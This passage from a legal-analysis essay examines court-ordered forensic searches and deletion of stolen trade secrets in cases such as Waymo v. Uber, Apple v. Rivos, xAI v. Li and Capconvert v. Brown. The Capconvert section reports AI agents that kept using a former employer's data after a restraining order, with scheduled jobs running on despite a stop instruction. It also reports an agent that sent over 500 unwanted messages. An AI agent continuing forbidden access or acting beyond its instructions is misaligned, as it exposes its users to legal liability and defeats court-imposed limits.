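So the expert's findings do not show that the 14,000 files reached Uber. Levandowski told Stroz in March 2016 that 16 of Otto's roughly 30 employees had come from Google, and any of them might have remembered how Google's software worked. The files Levandowski downloaded in bulk were design files and schematics from a store that included LiDAR material, but the adverse findings concerned software. No public evidence connects those findings with the source code that Stroz left unreviewed.

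The findings are harder to reconcile with Khosrowshahi's broader belief that no trade secrets had reached Uber. He could still have been right, because "intellectual property" also includes patents and copyright, and the settlement may have set a stricter standard than trade secret law does. Waymo's reading is more natural, because the parties had hired the expert to look for misappropriation, but in its filing, Uber admitted only to adverse findings.

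### Putting a price on the finding

In *Gallagher*, an item that the expert identified as stolen was removed from the defendants' computers. Uber, by contrast, expected that it could either change the software or pay for a licence. That choice is practical for a function built into a large system, where removal might break other parts, and it gives the owner a remedy even if nobody can trace how the information got there. It also gives a developer a financial reason to keep a rival's methods out of its product.

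A licence doesn't restore secrecy, however. If Uber paid, its engineers could keep using the disputed functions, and Waymo would have money instead of an advantage over a competitor. An owner who can collect fees also has a reason to claim as many functions as possible. With Waymo's 121 trade secrets, an expert might have to do a lot of work before deciding which resemblances count.

Attaching money to the finding also made the outcome of the confidential review public, though probably not by design. Uber was private when it settled, but by November 2019 it had public shareholders and had to warn them about significant risks. It therefore disclosed the outcome in its quarterly report within months, whereas the public waited eight years for excerpts from the expert's report on Huawei.

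Uber did not say in its warning whether it would pay or redesign. On December 7, 2020, Uber (2020) reported an agreement under which Aurora Innovation, another developer of self-driving vehicles, would acquire Uber's self-driving unit. The software that the expert had reviewed presumably went with the unit to Aurora, which had not been a party to the settlement.

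## Apple v. Rivos and the cleaning of a whole company's systems

*Waymo v. Uber* was largely about what one engineer had taken. Apple faced the same problem on a larger scale when it sued Rivos, a chip design startup, on April 29, 2022. More than 40 Apple employees had joined Rivos in under a year, and Apple alleged that several had brought chip designs with them. If they had, the files could have been on almost any machine at Rivos. The companies eventually agreed to a forensic examination of Rivos's systems as part of a settlement.

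### What Apple alleged

Rivos started in about May 2021, in what it called "stealth mode". It planned to build systems-on-chip (SoCs) that would compete with those Apple designs for its phones and computers. An SoC combines processors, graphics and other components on one piece of silicon. According to MacRumors' *Apple Sues SoC Startup Rivos for Poaching Employees and Stealing Trade Secrets* (2022), Apple accused two former engineers, Ricky Wen and Bhasi Kaithamana, of taking "gigabytes" of specifications and design files.

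Apple (2022) gave the details in a motion three weeks later. Wen accepted a job at Rivos on July 23, 2021, and over the next three days copied about 390 gigabytes from his work computer to a personal hard drive. The computer held about 200 gigabytes of photos and films, presumably his own, and more than 400 gigabytes of Apple's confidential information. Apple's lawyers argued in part that the photos and films left at least 190 gigabytes of the copied data unexplained. Kaithamana allegedly copied nearly 2,000 documents into a folder called "APPLE_WORK_DOCS", then connected a USB drive seven times within a day. Both men had signed a checklist on leaving, confirming that they had returned or destroyed everything.

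Apple made similar claims about more than a dozen others. It said one had kept backups of an entire work drive at home and at least nine had wiped their Apple devices before leaving. No court decided whether any of this was true. If the nine did wipe their devices, Apple lost much of the evidence of what they copied, and any reference set it gave an examiner would have had gaps.

Kaithamana, who had already left Rivos, agreed to a court order requiring him to return Apple's information, stop using it and let a third party search his devices. Apple asked Wen and Rivos for the same access, but their lawyers refused.

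### How far the court would let Apple search

A year later, Apple was still trying to get forensic images of the devices and accounts that had held its files. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins denied the request in the *Order on Disputed Discovery Issues* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, because the defendants had offered to give the images to the forensic firm FTI instead. He gave them ten days to do so. He also refused to order images from 13 former Apple employees who were not defendants and had agreed to produce documents that matched Apple's search terms. Apple's broadest request was for Rivos to search the documents of every former Apple employee on its staff, which Cousins called speculative and too burdensome.

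FTI Technology has published an account of an unnamed case that closely resembles this one, though the resemblance doesn't prove that they are the same case. A district court appointed FTI as the neutral in a dispute between two technology companies over departing employees, and FTI received 35 terabytes of data, including more than 100 images of devices. Its staff wrote software to extract records from Spotlight, the index that Apple's computers keep of their contents. Those records can show when someone opened, downloaded or printed a file. The account describes gathering evidence and doesn't mention removing anything.

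In August 2023 Judge Edward Davila dismissed Apple's trade secret claims against Rivos itself. He wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets does not amount to misappropriation," as quoted by the legal blog Employment Law Worldview. According to the law firm Proskauer, he noted Apple's allegation that Rivos's chief executive had advised recruits not to keep Apple's information. He also dismissed the trade secret claims against two employees who had kept access to Apple files on synchronised drives, but let the claims continue against those who had transferred files shortly before joining Rivos. Fortune (2023) reported that Apple could file a revised complaint. Rivos countersued in September.

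After more than a year of litigation, Apple was arguably further from a search of Rivos's systems than when it began. A judge who finds no adequate claim against a company has little reason to order an examiner to search its servers, even if a dozen of its engineers keep stolen files at home. Apple eventually got the wider search by agreement.

### How the case ended

Apple and six former engineers dropped their claims against each other. According to Proskauer, the engineers promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's trade secrets. Law360's *Apple Settles Rivos Trade Secrets Fight With Ex-Engineers* mentions deletion among the terms. Apple and Rivos, the remaining parties, had the case paused in January 2024 while they negotiated.

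On February 9, Apple and Rivos told the court that they had signed an agreement that "potentially settles the case", according to Reuters' *Apple to settle trade secrets lawsuit against chip startup Rivos* (2024). The agreement provided for remediation "based on a forensic examination of Rivos systems and other activities", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Apple is Settling Chip Secrets Theft Case Against Startup Rivos*. The companies expected to finish this process by March 15, according to PhoneArena's *Apple settles lawsuit that accused start-up from stealing its SoC trade secrets*, so the examiner had about five weeks. The word "potentially" suggests that Apple would not give up its claims until the work was done.

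JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) lists the Rivos case as settled in 2024, so Apple was presumably satisfied with the examination. The companies never published its results. The public does not know who the examiner was, which systems the search covered, whether it found any of Apple's files, or whether anyone searched again after the removal. The quoted words don't support PhoneArena's claim that Apple itself would go through Rivos's systems, and Rivos would have had good reason to object to a competitor reading its designs.

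The reference set also stayed secret. Judge Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Apple black out the descriptions of its trade secrets (*Sealing Order*, 2024). The titles of the documents he sealed show that Apple had updated its list at least six times, with the fifth and sixth versions two days apart. An examiner can't work from a list that changes every few days, so the parties would have had to settle on one version before the search began.

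Pitts refused to seal references to patents and to open-source code on GitHub, because anyone could already read them. Rivos had cited them when discussing technology that Apple claimed as secret, presumably to argue that some of it was public. If so, the examiner could have faced the same difficulty on Rivos's servers, where a file might match Apple's description but come from a published patent.

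### Searching 41 million documents

The details of Rivos's examination are unknown, but TCDI, a company that processes documents for lawsuits, has described a clean-up of similar scale for an international manufacturer it does not name. All the figures are TCDI's own and come from a page advertising its services, so they deserve some caution, though the method it describes is plausible.

The manufacturer had hired people from a competitor, and their files had spread through its email and shared drives. A court ordered the manufacturer to find and remove all of the competitor's trade secrets. Another firm tried first, relying mainly on keyword searches, but the court found the result insufficient. Meanwhile, the manufacturer wanted to sell the business but could not until it showed that the secrets were gone.

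A keyword search finds only documents that contain a word the searcher thought of. That may work on the laptop of someone who left last week with a folder of the old employer's files. But after a year or two at another company, an engineer may have pasted a paragraph from those files into a new report, removed the old project's code name and replaced its abbreviations with the new employer's. More general search terms will find the report, along with most of the new employer's other documents if both companies are manufacturers in the same industry.

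Similarity search starts from whole documents. In one common method, software counts the words in each document and treats the counts as coordinates. It then scores two documents by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Suppose the stolen document is a recipe for making a chip:

| | "etch" | "wafer" | "anneal" | "holiday" | Similarity to the recipe |
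|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen recipe | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten memo | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Notice to staff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.11 |

For the memo, the calculation is (4×3 + 3×3 + 2×1) / (√29 × √19), or 23/23.5. A search for the recipe's code name would miss the memo, and a search for "wafer" would return the staff notice too. The similarity score separates them easily. Real systems use thousands of words and give rare ones more weight, but they still work poorly on documents with few words, such as circuit drawings or tables of measurements. They also give high scores to the manufacturer's own recipes, because companies that make the same kind of product describe it in similar language.

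The second clean-up went roughly as follows:

1. After negotiation, the parties narrowed the manufacturer's 33 terabytes of data to the 13 that it needed to keep operating. The forensic firm Stroz Friedberg, which had earlier investigated Otto's employees for Uber, collected this data.
2. TCDI processed it, and it expanded to 22 terabytes, or about 41 million documents. Data usually grows at this stage as software unpacks compressed folders and email attachments.
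3. TCDI ranked the documents by their similarity to a *seed set*, the known trade secret documents from an earlier injunction.
4. It used the results to train a second ranking program. As reviewers mark documents, a program of this kind learns from their decisions and moves similar documents up the list. TCDI also drew on the competitor's descriptions of its secrets, public reference material and some search terms of its own.
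5. It set a cutoff in the ranking, which left 400,000 to 500,000 documents for people to review. Reviewers checked image-heavy files separately, and the manufacturer's engineers helped confirm what was a secret.
6. Stroz Friedberg removed the material on site, using a report for each machine and another covering the company's servers.
7. The manufacturer had kept working throughout, so the two firms collected and cleaned the data created since the first round.

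The seventh step is easy to overlook. An examiner who images a laptop can keep its owner from using it for a few days, but a company can't go several months without sending email. The day after TCDI collected the data, an employee could have copied a secret from an uncleaned server to a new file.

TCDI writes that its client showed full compliance and removed "all identified trade secrets". That claim covers only the secrets that were identified, and the manufacturer's engineers had a say in which documents counted. The manufacturer also hired TCDI and Stroz Friedberg, which made them party experts. The competitor could at least test the work, since TCDI's witnesses testified and gave two rounds of depositions. TCDI doesn't explain what happened to the 20 terabytes, about 60% of the total, that the parties left out of the search. Leaving them out did no harm if the manufacturer wiped those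 drives, but if it put them in storage, most of its data went unsearched.

### Estimating what the search missed

Even within the 13 terabytes, reviewers never looked at about 99% of the documents, because the software had ranked them as unlikely to matter. Someone has to check that ranking, usually by having people read a random sample of the unread documents, which lawyers call an *elusion test*. TCDI does not report the result of one, so the example below uses its totals with an invented sample.

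Suppose reviewers read 500,000 of the 41 million documents, leaving 40.5 million. An expert draws 1,500 of these at random, reads them all and finds no trade secret. If a fraction *p* of the unread documents contain secrets, the chance of finding none in 1,500 draws is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The expert can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.2% of the 40.5 million documents contain a secret, but that could still be 81,000 documents.

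The true number may well be zero, since 81,000 is an upper limit and not an estimate. The trouble is that a sample of 1,500 can't distinguish zero from several thousand. A larger sample helps slowly:

| Documents sampled, none containing a secret | Most that could remain (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | about 81,000 |
| 15,000 | about 8,100 |
| 121,500 | about 1,000 |
| 1.2 million | about 100 |

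To be 95% sure of finding a single remaining document, the expert would have to read 95% of the collection, or more than 38 million documents, so sampling would have little advantage over reading everything.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every trade secret they read. If they notice only four in five, there could still be up to about 101,000 documents containing trade secrets after the same clean sample of 1,500. Finding even one secret in the sample would change the estimate. Finding two would suggest about 54,000 in the whole set, and a court would probably want the ranking done again.

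An expert can improve on this by sampling unevenly, reading many more of the documents just below the cutoff, which are the likeliest to contain secrets, than of those ranked lowest. After finding one secret, the expert can also use its hash value to find every exact copy across the company. Many of the 81,000 could be copies of the same few attachments, in which case far fewer distinct secrets would still be missing. But a competitor may need only one copy of a secret, so a low percentage of missed documents is less reassuring here than in ordinary discovery, where most of the relevant evidence is usually enough for the parties.

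### When the owner may audit

An owner can ask to look for itself instead of relying on the other side's statistics. Akoustis Technologies, which made radio filters for phones and other wireless devices, had to accept this. After a jury awarded its competitor Qorvo nearly $40 million, a federal judge ordered Qorvo's trade secrets purged from Akoustis's systems, according to Morris Nichols' *Qorvo Wins Permanent Injunction, Following Nearly $40mm Jury Verdict* (2024), an announcement by Qorvo's lawyers. Bondoro's *Case Summary* reports that compliance required extensive reviews and purges of files, that Akoustis hired an outside vendor to oversee them, and that Qorvo had the right to audit the work.

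Akoustis then went bankrupt and had to sell its assets. TCDI describes a client in a similar situation, including a planned sale, but its page lists no name, date or court, so we can only guess that the client was Akoustis.

The sale shows why a buyer cares about the cleaning. The draft order in Akoustis Technologies' *Notice of Filing of Revised Proposed Sale Order and Asset Purchase Agreement* (2025) provided that nothing the buyer received would "incorporate, use or be derived from" Qorvo's secrets. Machines would be factory reset before the buyer received them, unless they were on a list of clean equipment or Qorvo agreed otherwise. A reset doesn't require anyone to recognise a secret to remove it, but it is a blunt method and may leave data that a laboratory could recover.

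Under the same draft, the injunction against Akoustis would no longer apply to the assets once their new owner, a subsidiary of SpaceX, had bought them. Qorvo could sue only over what the buyer later did with the assets, so it would have no claim over a file that the cleaning had missed, at least until the buyer used it. K&L Gates (2025), which advised Akoustis, reported in May that the sale had gone through under an order of the bankruptcy court. The order's final terms may differ from the draft.

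A smaller case went further by making the defendants pay for an audit. Moement, which sells MoeGo, scheduling software for pet groomers, sued a competitor, Groomore, on the same day that Apple sued Rivos. In May 2025 a jury found that Groomore and its chief executive, Chunliang Lin, had misappropriated the source code of MoeGo's first version and infringed its copyright. MoeGo (2025) called the verdict a victory for integrity in pet care technology. For the trade secrets, the jury found Lin liable for $184,846 in Moement's losses and $387,216 in unjust gains.

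Moement then asked for a permanent injunction that would bar the defendants from possessing or using its information, require them to find, quarantine and destroy what they had, and let Moement audit their systems and records at the defendants' expense. Judge Wesley Hsu of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California granted the motion in part on July 29, 2025. The *Order re Plaintiff’s Motion for Permanent Injunction as to Defendants Groomore, Inc* summarised an injunction that would include all three measures, with one audit of each defendant, and left the full text to a separate order.

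Hsu's summary is stricter than anything Apple obtained from a judge. It covers possession as well as use. Davila had thought possession insufficient for a trade secret claim, but Hsu had a jury's verdict and could also rely on copyright and on Lin's broken contracts. The summary also covers any confidential information "copied or derived from, in whole or in part" MoeGo's first version. An auditor would therefore have to look for the old files and also compare Groomore's current program with MoeGo's, much as the expert in *Cisco v. Huawei* compared two companies' router code.

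Hsu gave the audit to Moement and did not mention a neutral examiner in his summary. This choice is questionable because Moement's engineers could learn from any honest work in Groomore's program.

Timing also matters because Moement gets only one audit. The defendants may not have finished deleting if it inspects too early, but waiting gives them longer to move files. The copy of Moement's customer database that came up at trial was in co-defendant Jie Zhang's GitHub account, so an audit confined to Groomore's computers could easily miss another copy. Hsu did extend the injunction to Zhang, who had defaulted. Collecting the cost of the audit may be harder, since Groomore filed for bankruptcy in the months before the trial and the bankruptcy judge lifted the automatic stay only for Moement's injunction claim.

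## xAI v. Li: an order against an engineer leaving an AI company

Judge Hsu let Moement audit Groomore only after a jury had found against the defendants. Five weeks later, on September 2, 2025, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted the AI company xAI a temporary restraining order against Xuechen Li, a former engineer it had sued five days earlier. Li had helped train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had accepted a job at its rival OpenAI. The order barred him from working on generative AI there or at any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files.

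### The agreement before the lawsuit

According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to all of its technology. On July 25, 2025, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage. He resigned three days later, and on his last day he signed a document certifying that he had returned everything. xAI discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of its security logs.

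Li had allegedly deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. Because of the compression, an examiner would have to unpack every archive before using hash values to look for exact copies.

xAI says Li admitted all this at two meetings, with his lawyer present, and in a handwritten statement. On August 18 he signed an agreement that let a forensic firm working for xAI or its lawyers image his devices and accounts. xAI could then delete whatever confidential information it found. The firm would have been a party expert, and Li accepted that.

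The agreement broke down within days. Li had not supplied the current password for the account that mattered most. He had changed it on August 11, after receiving xAI's demand letter, and his lawyer said he no longer remembered it. On the devices he had handed over, xAI also found signs of accounts he had not listed, some allegedly containing its material. xAI sued on August 28.

### What Lin ordered

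Lin signed a modified version of the order xAI had asked for, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Its main terms were:

- *Surrender.* Within three business days, Li had to give up his personal devices, email and cloud storage for up to 14 days, so that a forensic examination could "identify, remediate, and/or delete" xAI's information. He also had to return any paper copies.
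- *Locations.* He had to list in writing every place, device and account where any of the information was or had ever been.
- *Passwords.* He had to provide every password and access code, leave them unchanged for the 14 days, and help xAI reset any he had forgotten.
- *Access and deletion.* He could not log in to his existing devices and accounts. He also could not delete or alter anything relating to the information, or wipe any device he had used since joining xAI.
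- *Possession and use.* He could not possess, use or share the information, or anything derived from it.
- *Work.* He could have no role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI "has confirmed" that all its information in his possession or control was gone.
- *Conversation.* Until then, he could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's staff, suppliers or customers.
- *Evidence.* He had seven days to answer written questions under oath and hand over documents, and ten days to sit for a deposition.

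Because the order barred Li from both possessing and deleting the files, his only lawful course was to hand everything over untouched. This is a sensible precaution against someone who may already have cleared his logs, and it avoids a repeat of *Trace3*, where the defendants deleted the files themselves and swore they had. Li could still buy a new phone and open new accounts, provided he moved nothing to them from the old ones.

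The order has gaps at the examination stage. It doesn't specify who will examine the devices or require a second search after files are deleted. It also doesn't require anyone to keep an image of the devices before deleting files, a step Mrs Justice Slade required in *Gallagher*.

### Leaving the confirmation to xAI

Lin did not name a neutral examiner. She mentioned imaging by a third party only as an example of how Li could withhold any privileged communications with his lawyers and hand over the rest of his data.

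There is a reasonable case for leaving the confirmation to xAI. Its engineers wrote the code, so they could recognise an edited fragment that an outsider might miss. A neutral examiner would have needed a reference set, perhaps including Grok's source code, and each extra copy would also have to be protected. In *Waymo v. Uber*, some of the missing files ended up with the investigators. xAI could also start at once, whereas in *Genworth* the parties had ten days just to agree on an expert. Li had already consented to something similar in his employment agreement, which required him to give xAI access to his systems to verify deletion.

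The usual objection to a plaintiff's expert is that the expert will see a competitor's secrets. That objection was also weaker here than in a search of a company, because Li had not started at OpenAI, though his phone might well have held messages from its recruiters.

But xAI competes with OpenAI for engineers and gained from every week Li stayed away from OpenAI. Lin set no standard for the confirmation, no deadline for giving it and no procedure for challenging a refusal. Li could ask her to change the order, but he would have had to show that the files were gone without being able to open his own devices.

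xAI would not have needed to act in bad faith to withhold confirmation. A careful lawyer would hesitate to confirm that *all* the information was gone while one account stayed locked and others might be undisclosed. The employment agreement also defined confidential information to include ideas and know-how, some of which Li carried in his head. Lin presumably had files in mind, but read literally, her condition was impossible to meet.

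California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely of what a person knows, before a judge can restrict that person's employment. Li's alleged admissions gave Lin such evidence, so some restriction was justified. A restriction that only the former employer can lift is harder to defend, because it can work much like a noncompete agreement.

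The order gave Li some protection because all of it would lapse on October 7 unless Lin or the parties extended it. Lin could have protected him better, with little delay, by giving xAI a week after the examination to confirm deletion or explain in writing what was still missing. A neutral examiner could then have checked only the disputed items.

### The privilege against self-incrimination

The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, and Li learned he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation. Stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count.

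At the September 2 hearing, Li's lawyer conceded that Judge Lin would issue an order. But he warned that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself and that other parts could require access to seized electronics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government can't compel people to testify against themselves. People can also invoke this privilege in a civil case if a truthful answer might help a prosecutor. The privilege covers what a person is made to communicate, so it usually doesn't protect the contents of files the person created voluntarily. FBI agents with a warrant can therefore take a laptop and read its files without asking the owner anything.

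A list of locations is different because if Li wrote that a particular cloud account had held xAI's source code, he would be admitting that he had the code and knew where it was. His lawyers argued that xAI had designed its requests to give the police a "link in the chain". Handing over a device can also communicate that it exists, that he controls it and that it holds what the judge asked for. Courts give less protection to such an act when the authorities already know those facts.

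Passwords are harder to classify. Someone who supplies a working password shows control of the account, and American courts disagree about whether this disclosure is protected. Pennsylvania's highest court has refused to make a suspect reveal a password, while New Jersey's has allowed it.

Prosecutors might have learned fairly little from the password to the account that xAI had traced through its own logs, but they could have learned a great deal from a list of accounts that xAI did not know about. The privilege is therefore likely to be strongest for locations that an examiner has no other way to discover.

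Lin divided the order accordingly. She treated the clauses that required Li to hand over or disclose something (the surrender, the list, the passwords and the evidence) as possibly protected. He had until the next day to identify what he would refuse to do, and both sides had until September 8 to file arguments. The bans on access, deletion, use and competing work took effect at once because they did not appear to raise the issue, since Li could obey them without disclosing anything.

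Li invoked the privilege against many of xAI's requests, especially those asking him to identify devices, accounts or people who might have received xAI's data. On September 9, Lin ruled that Li had to attend the deposition and respond to the requests, but could claim the privilege question by question. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties. Beck Reed Riden's summary of the ruling, the source used here, does not mention a decision on the passwords or the surrender of devices.

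In a civil case, a court may draw an unfavourable inference from a defendant's silence, which could help xAI win but would not help it find a copy. Evidence from third parties is more useful for finding copies. In *Genworth*, Charles Schwab's emails exposed a missing computer. A cloud company's records may similarly show when someone logged in and what they uploaded, but they can't reveal a hard drive kept offline.

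Under Lin's division, Li also made it harder to end his own ban on working by staying silent, because xAI could hardly confirm deletion from accounts it could not identify or open. He was free to use the privilege, but he could lose months of work in his field by doing so.

### What became of Li's devices and his job

Lin's original order set a hearing on a longer injunction for October 7, which was later rescheduled for December 2, 2025. The restraining order let the parties agree to postpone the hearing only if they also agreed to extend the order, so the ban probably lasted until December.

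The latest news of Li is from June, when *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reported that xAI was still suing him and that he denied wrongdoing. That denial is hard to reconcile with the handwritten statement xAI describes. Neither that article nor Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) mentions a completed examination, a later injunction or a criminal charge, but both are short news stories that could easily omit any of these. They also leave open whether the FBI has returned the devices, whether anyone got into the locked account and whether xAI ever confirmed deletion.

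OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there. Beck Reed Riden gives two accounts of the timing. In the first, OpenAI told the court that it had revoked the offer shortly after Li accepted it, which he had done by August 1. In the second, OpenAI revoked it after the restraining order. If the first is right, the offer may already have been withdrawn when Lin imposed the ban, though the ban still barred Li from working for any other competitor.

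### Why no one examined OpenAI's systems

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached eight employees in a scheme to get xAI's secrets. One of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to a personal device. OpenAI replied that he had deleted the code before starting work there. An examiner could have tested that claim on Fraiture's device and searched OpenAI's servers for the same files, but the case never reached that stage.

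In an American federal court, a plaintiff must allege facts that make its claim plausible. If it doesn't, the judge can dismiss the claim before the plaintiff has any general right to see the defendant's documents or servers. Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI for this reason in February 2026, but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). xAI had described what its employees did before they left, but had alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the employees used the files in their new jobs.

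The restraining order against Li had weakened this claim. Because Li never started at OpenAI, Lin saw no basis for inferring that the company had used what he took. Beck Reed Riden treats this as a tactical drawback of xAI's early success, but it seems worth accepting for an owner that mainly wants to keep its code away from a competitor.

xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Its revised complaint centred on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On June 15 Lin dismissed the case without another chance to amend. Employers routinely ask candidates about past work, she reasoned, and xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential. At most, according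 to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, the complaint described the passive receipt of information, which is not misappropriation under the federal act.

xAI's difficulty was partly circular, since the best evidence of what OpenAI held would have been inside OpenAI. Waymo had escaped this problem by luck, when a supplier sent it drawings of a circuit board by mistake. Apple, whose claims against Rivos also failed at this stage, got its examination through a settlement. Lin's approach is still defensible, because under a looser rule an AI company could get a look at a rival's systems whenever an engineer changed jobs. Even with access, xAI would have faced the further problem of showing that a stolen file had influenced a trained model.

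OpenAI says it never acquired xAI's secrets. Lin did not decide whether that was true, because she was judging the complaint and no examiner had searched anything. If Li's presentation included confidential details, the dismissal left OpenAI under no order to find or remove any record of them.

xAI gave notice of appeal in July 2026. Hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to make it pay more than $1 million in legal fees for a case that "should never have been filed". In its opening brief in August, xAI argued that Lin had misapplied the act and improperly discounted allegations from its former employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). If the appeal succeeds, xAI can seek evidence from OpenAI's systems, but well over a year after the alleged copying. By then, routine deletion may have removed some of the logs that an examiner would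 need.

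## Capconvert v. Brown: an order covering AI agents and trained models

The order against Li, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covered anything derived from xAI's files, but Li never started at OpenAI, so there was no working AI system to test it on. In 2026 the same court dealt with a defendant who was already running AI systems. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), Capconvert alleged that Brown had secretly begun building Signyl while still employed there and had used Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's machine learning models.

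Both companies offer to help businesses appear in search results and in chatbots' answers. Brown worked with *AI agents*, programs in which a language model opens files, runs other programs and carries out tasks in several steps. Shortly after suing, Capconvert obtained a temporary restraining order that barred Brown and Signyl from "interacting with, using, disclosing, or making available" its information. The order also covered any bot or agent developed, trained or prompted with that information.

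The court issued a preliminary injunction on May 26, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported that the court thought Capconvert was likely to win. The court also found Signyl's website "plainly false" because it claimed work for more than 200 brands when Signyl had no clients. Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026) quotes the court asking "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?" Alsup had faced a much harder choice over Uber's self-driving programme. An order that put every affected agent out of use would also be harder to justify against a company with hundreds of customers.

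### Developed, trained or prompted

*Developed* concerns how someone built the agent. An agent usually combines a language model rented from another company with the developer's own code, standing instructions and connections to other services. An examiner would compare the code and instructions with Capconvert's documents and read the version history, which records each change. A routine that Brown saved while he still had access to Capconvert's files would deserve closer scrutiny than one he wrote months later. If an AI coding assistant wrote the routine, the session records may list the files the assistant opened beforehand, even when the finished code shows no trace of them.

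The word *trained* concerns a model's weights. Small companies seldom train a language model from scratch. They more often *fine-tune* one, which means they continue training an existing model on a smaller set of their own examples. The examiner needs the file of examples, the request or script that started the training, and a log that connects both to the resulting model. Reading the weights would be almost useless because they contain no list of sources.

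*Prompted* is the broadest term. Anyone who pastes a client's spreadsheet into a chatbot and asks for a summary has prompted it using that information, although this normally doesn't change the model's weights. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* describes training data and routine interaction as the two typical ways secrets leak through AI, and warns that information can leave a company long before anyone trains a model on it. An examiner would have to search conversation histories, uploaded files and standing instructions, perhaps for thousands of sessions.

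Read literally, the order might bar Brown from a commercial chatbot used by millions of other people because he pasted one spreadsheet into it. It makes more sense to treat the "bot" as his own configuration, with its instructions, memory and files, since a new account with the same chatbot would start without any of Capconvert's information. An order like this should define "bot". The order also covered bots prompted "with reference to" Capconvert's information. Read very literally, that could include an agent Brown had told to stay out of Capconvert's files.

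All three verbs describe an agent's past, so Brown could not make an agent lawful to use by deleting Capconvert's files from its folders. The rule is strict, but it means the examiner does not have to work out what a model still retains or whether anyone can remove it. One Capconvert file in a training log is enough to bar the model's use. A missing log does not prove that a model is clean, so a developer who kept poor records may be unable to show that any of its agents are clean.

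### An agent that did not stop

Capconvert asked the court to consider holding the defendants in contempt. Its expert stated that AI assistants used to develop Signyl's models still had access to Capconvert's information after the restraining order. Brown admitted that the agents had continued to use the information. He said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS", and he described what followed as "stop-work and residual self-audit artifacts" from a background process that had kept running.

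A cron job is a task that a computer starts automatically at set times. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer, Chris Boyd, who had an agent email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave the agent access to his messaging account, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife.

Brown's explanation is technically plausible, but typing an instruction is a poor way to shut down an agent. The instruction reaches only one running session of the model. A separate program, the scheduler, will start a new session the next morning unless someone changes the schedule, and that session may have no record of the instruction. Cancelling a scheduled job also doesn't end one that is already running. Brown could have stopped the agents by ending their processes and revoking the keys they used to access files.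 The phrase "self-audit" suggests that an agent was also checking its own compliance, and it could hardly check Capconvert's files without opening them.

On July 28, 2026, a magistrate judge found that the defendants had violated the restraining order. The judge reasoned that Brown had a duty not to use any agent that had previously used Capconvert's data, so his distinction between the agent's conduct and his own "rings hollow". Brown also argued that he was "merely a lay person", but the judge answered that nothing in the record suggested Brown had asked a technical expert whether his method would work. The judge wrote that it was "self-evidently problematic" to make a technical argument about compliance while admitting a lack of technical expertise.

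The ruling seems right to me, because otherwise a defendant could evade almost any injunction by scheduling the forbidden work in advance.

Faegre Drinker concludes that federal courts may treat an AI agent's continuing access as the party's own use, whatever the party told the agent to do. That may be slightly too broad, because the order against Brown expressly covered bots. The judge did not have to decide how an older kind of injunction that only bars a person from "using" a secret would apply to a program that person had left running.

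### The device Brown did not hand over

The restraining order also required a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices. Capconvert complained that the defendants were resisting the examination, and the judge ordered them to show cause (explain why the court should not hold them in contempt).

Such an order does not yet punish anyone. Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt* describes a dispute over hotel booking proceeds in which the judge let the franchisor, G6, either justify itself in writing or end the matter by paying $406,958 within 48 hours. In *Logistics Guys Inc. v. Cuevas*, the defendants responded to a similar order, over a trade secret injunction, by filing four affidavits about their compliance a week later. Affidavits alone would be a weak answer from Brown, because the judge had just rejected his technical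 claims. Handing over the device would be a stronger one, although some of the evidence might be gone if an agent had been running on it for months.

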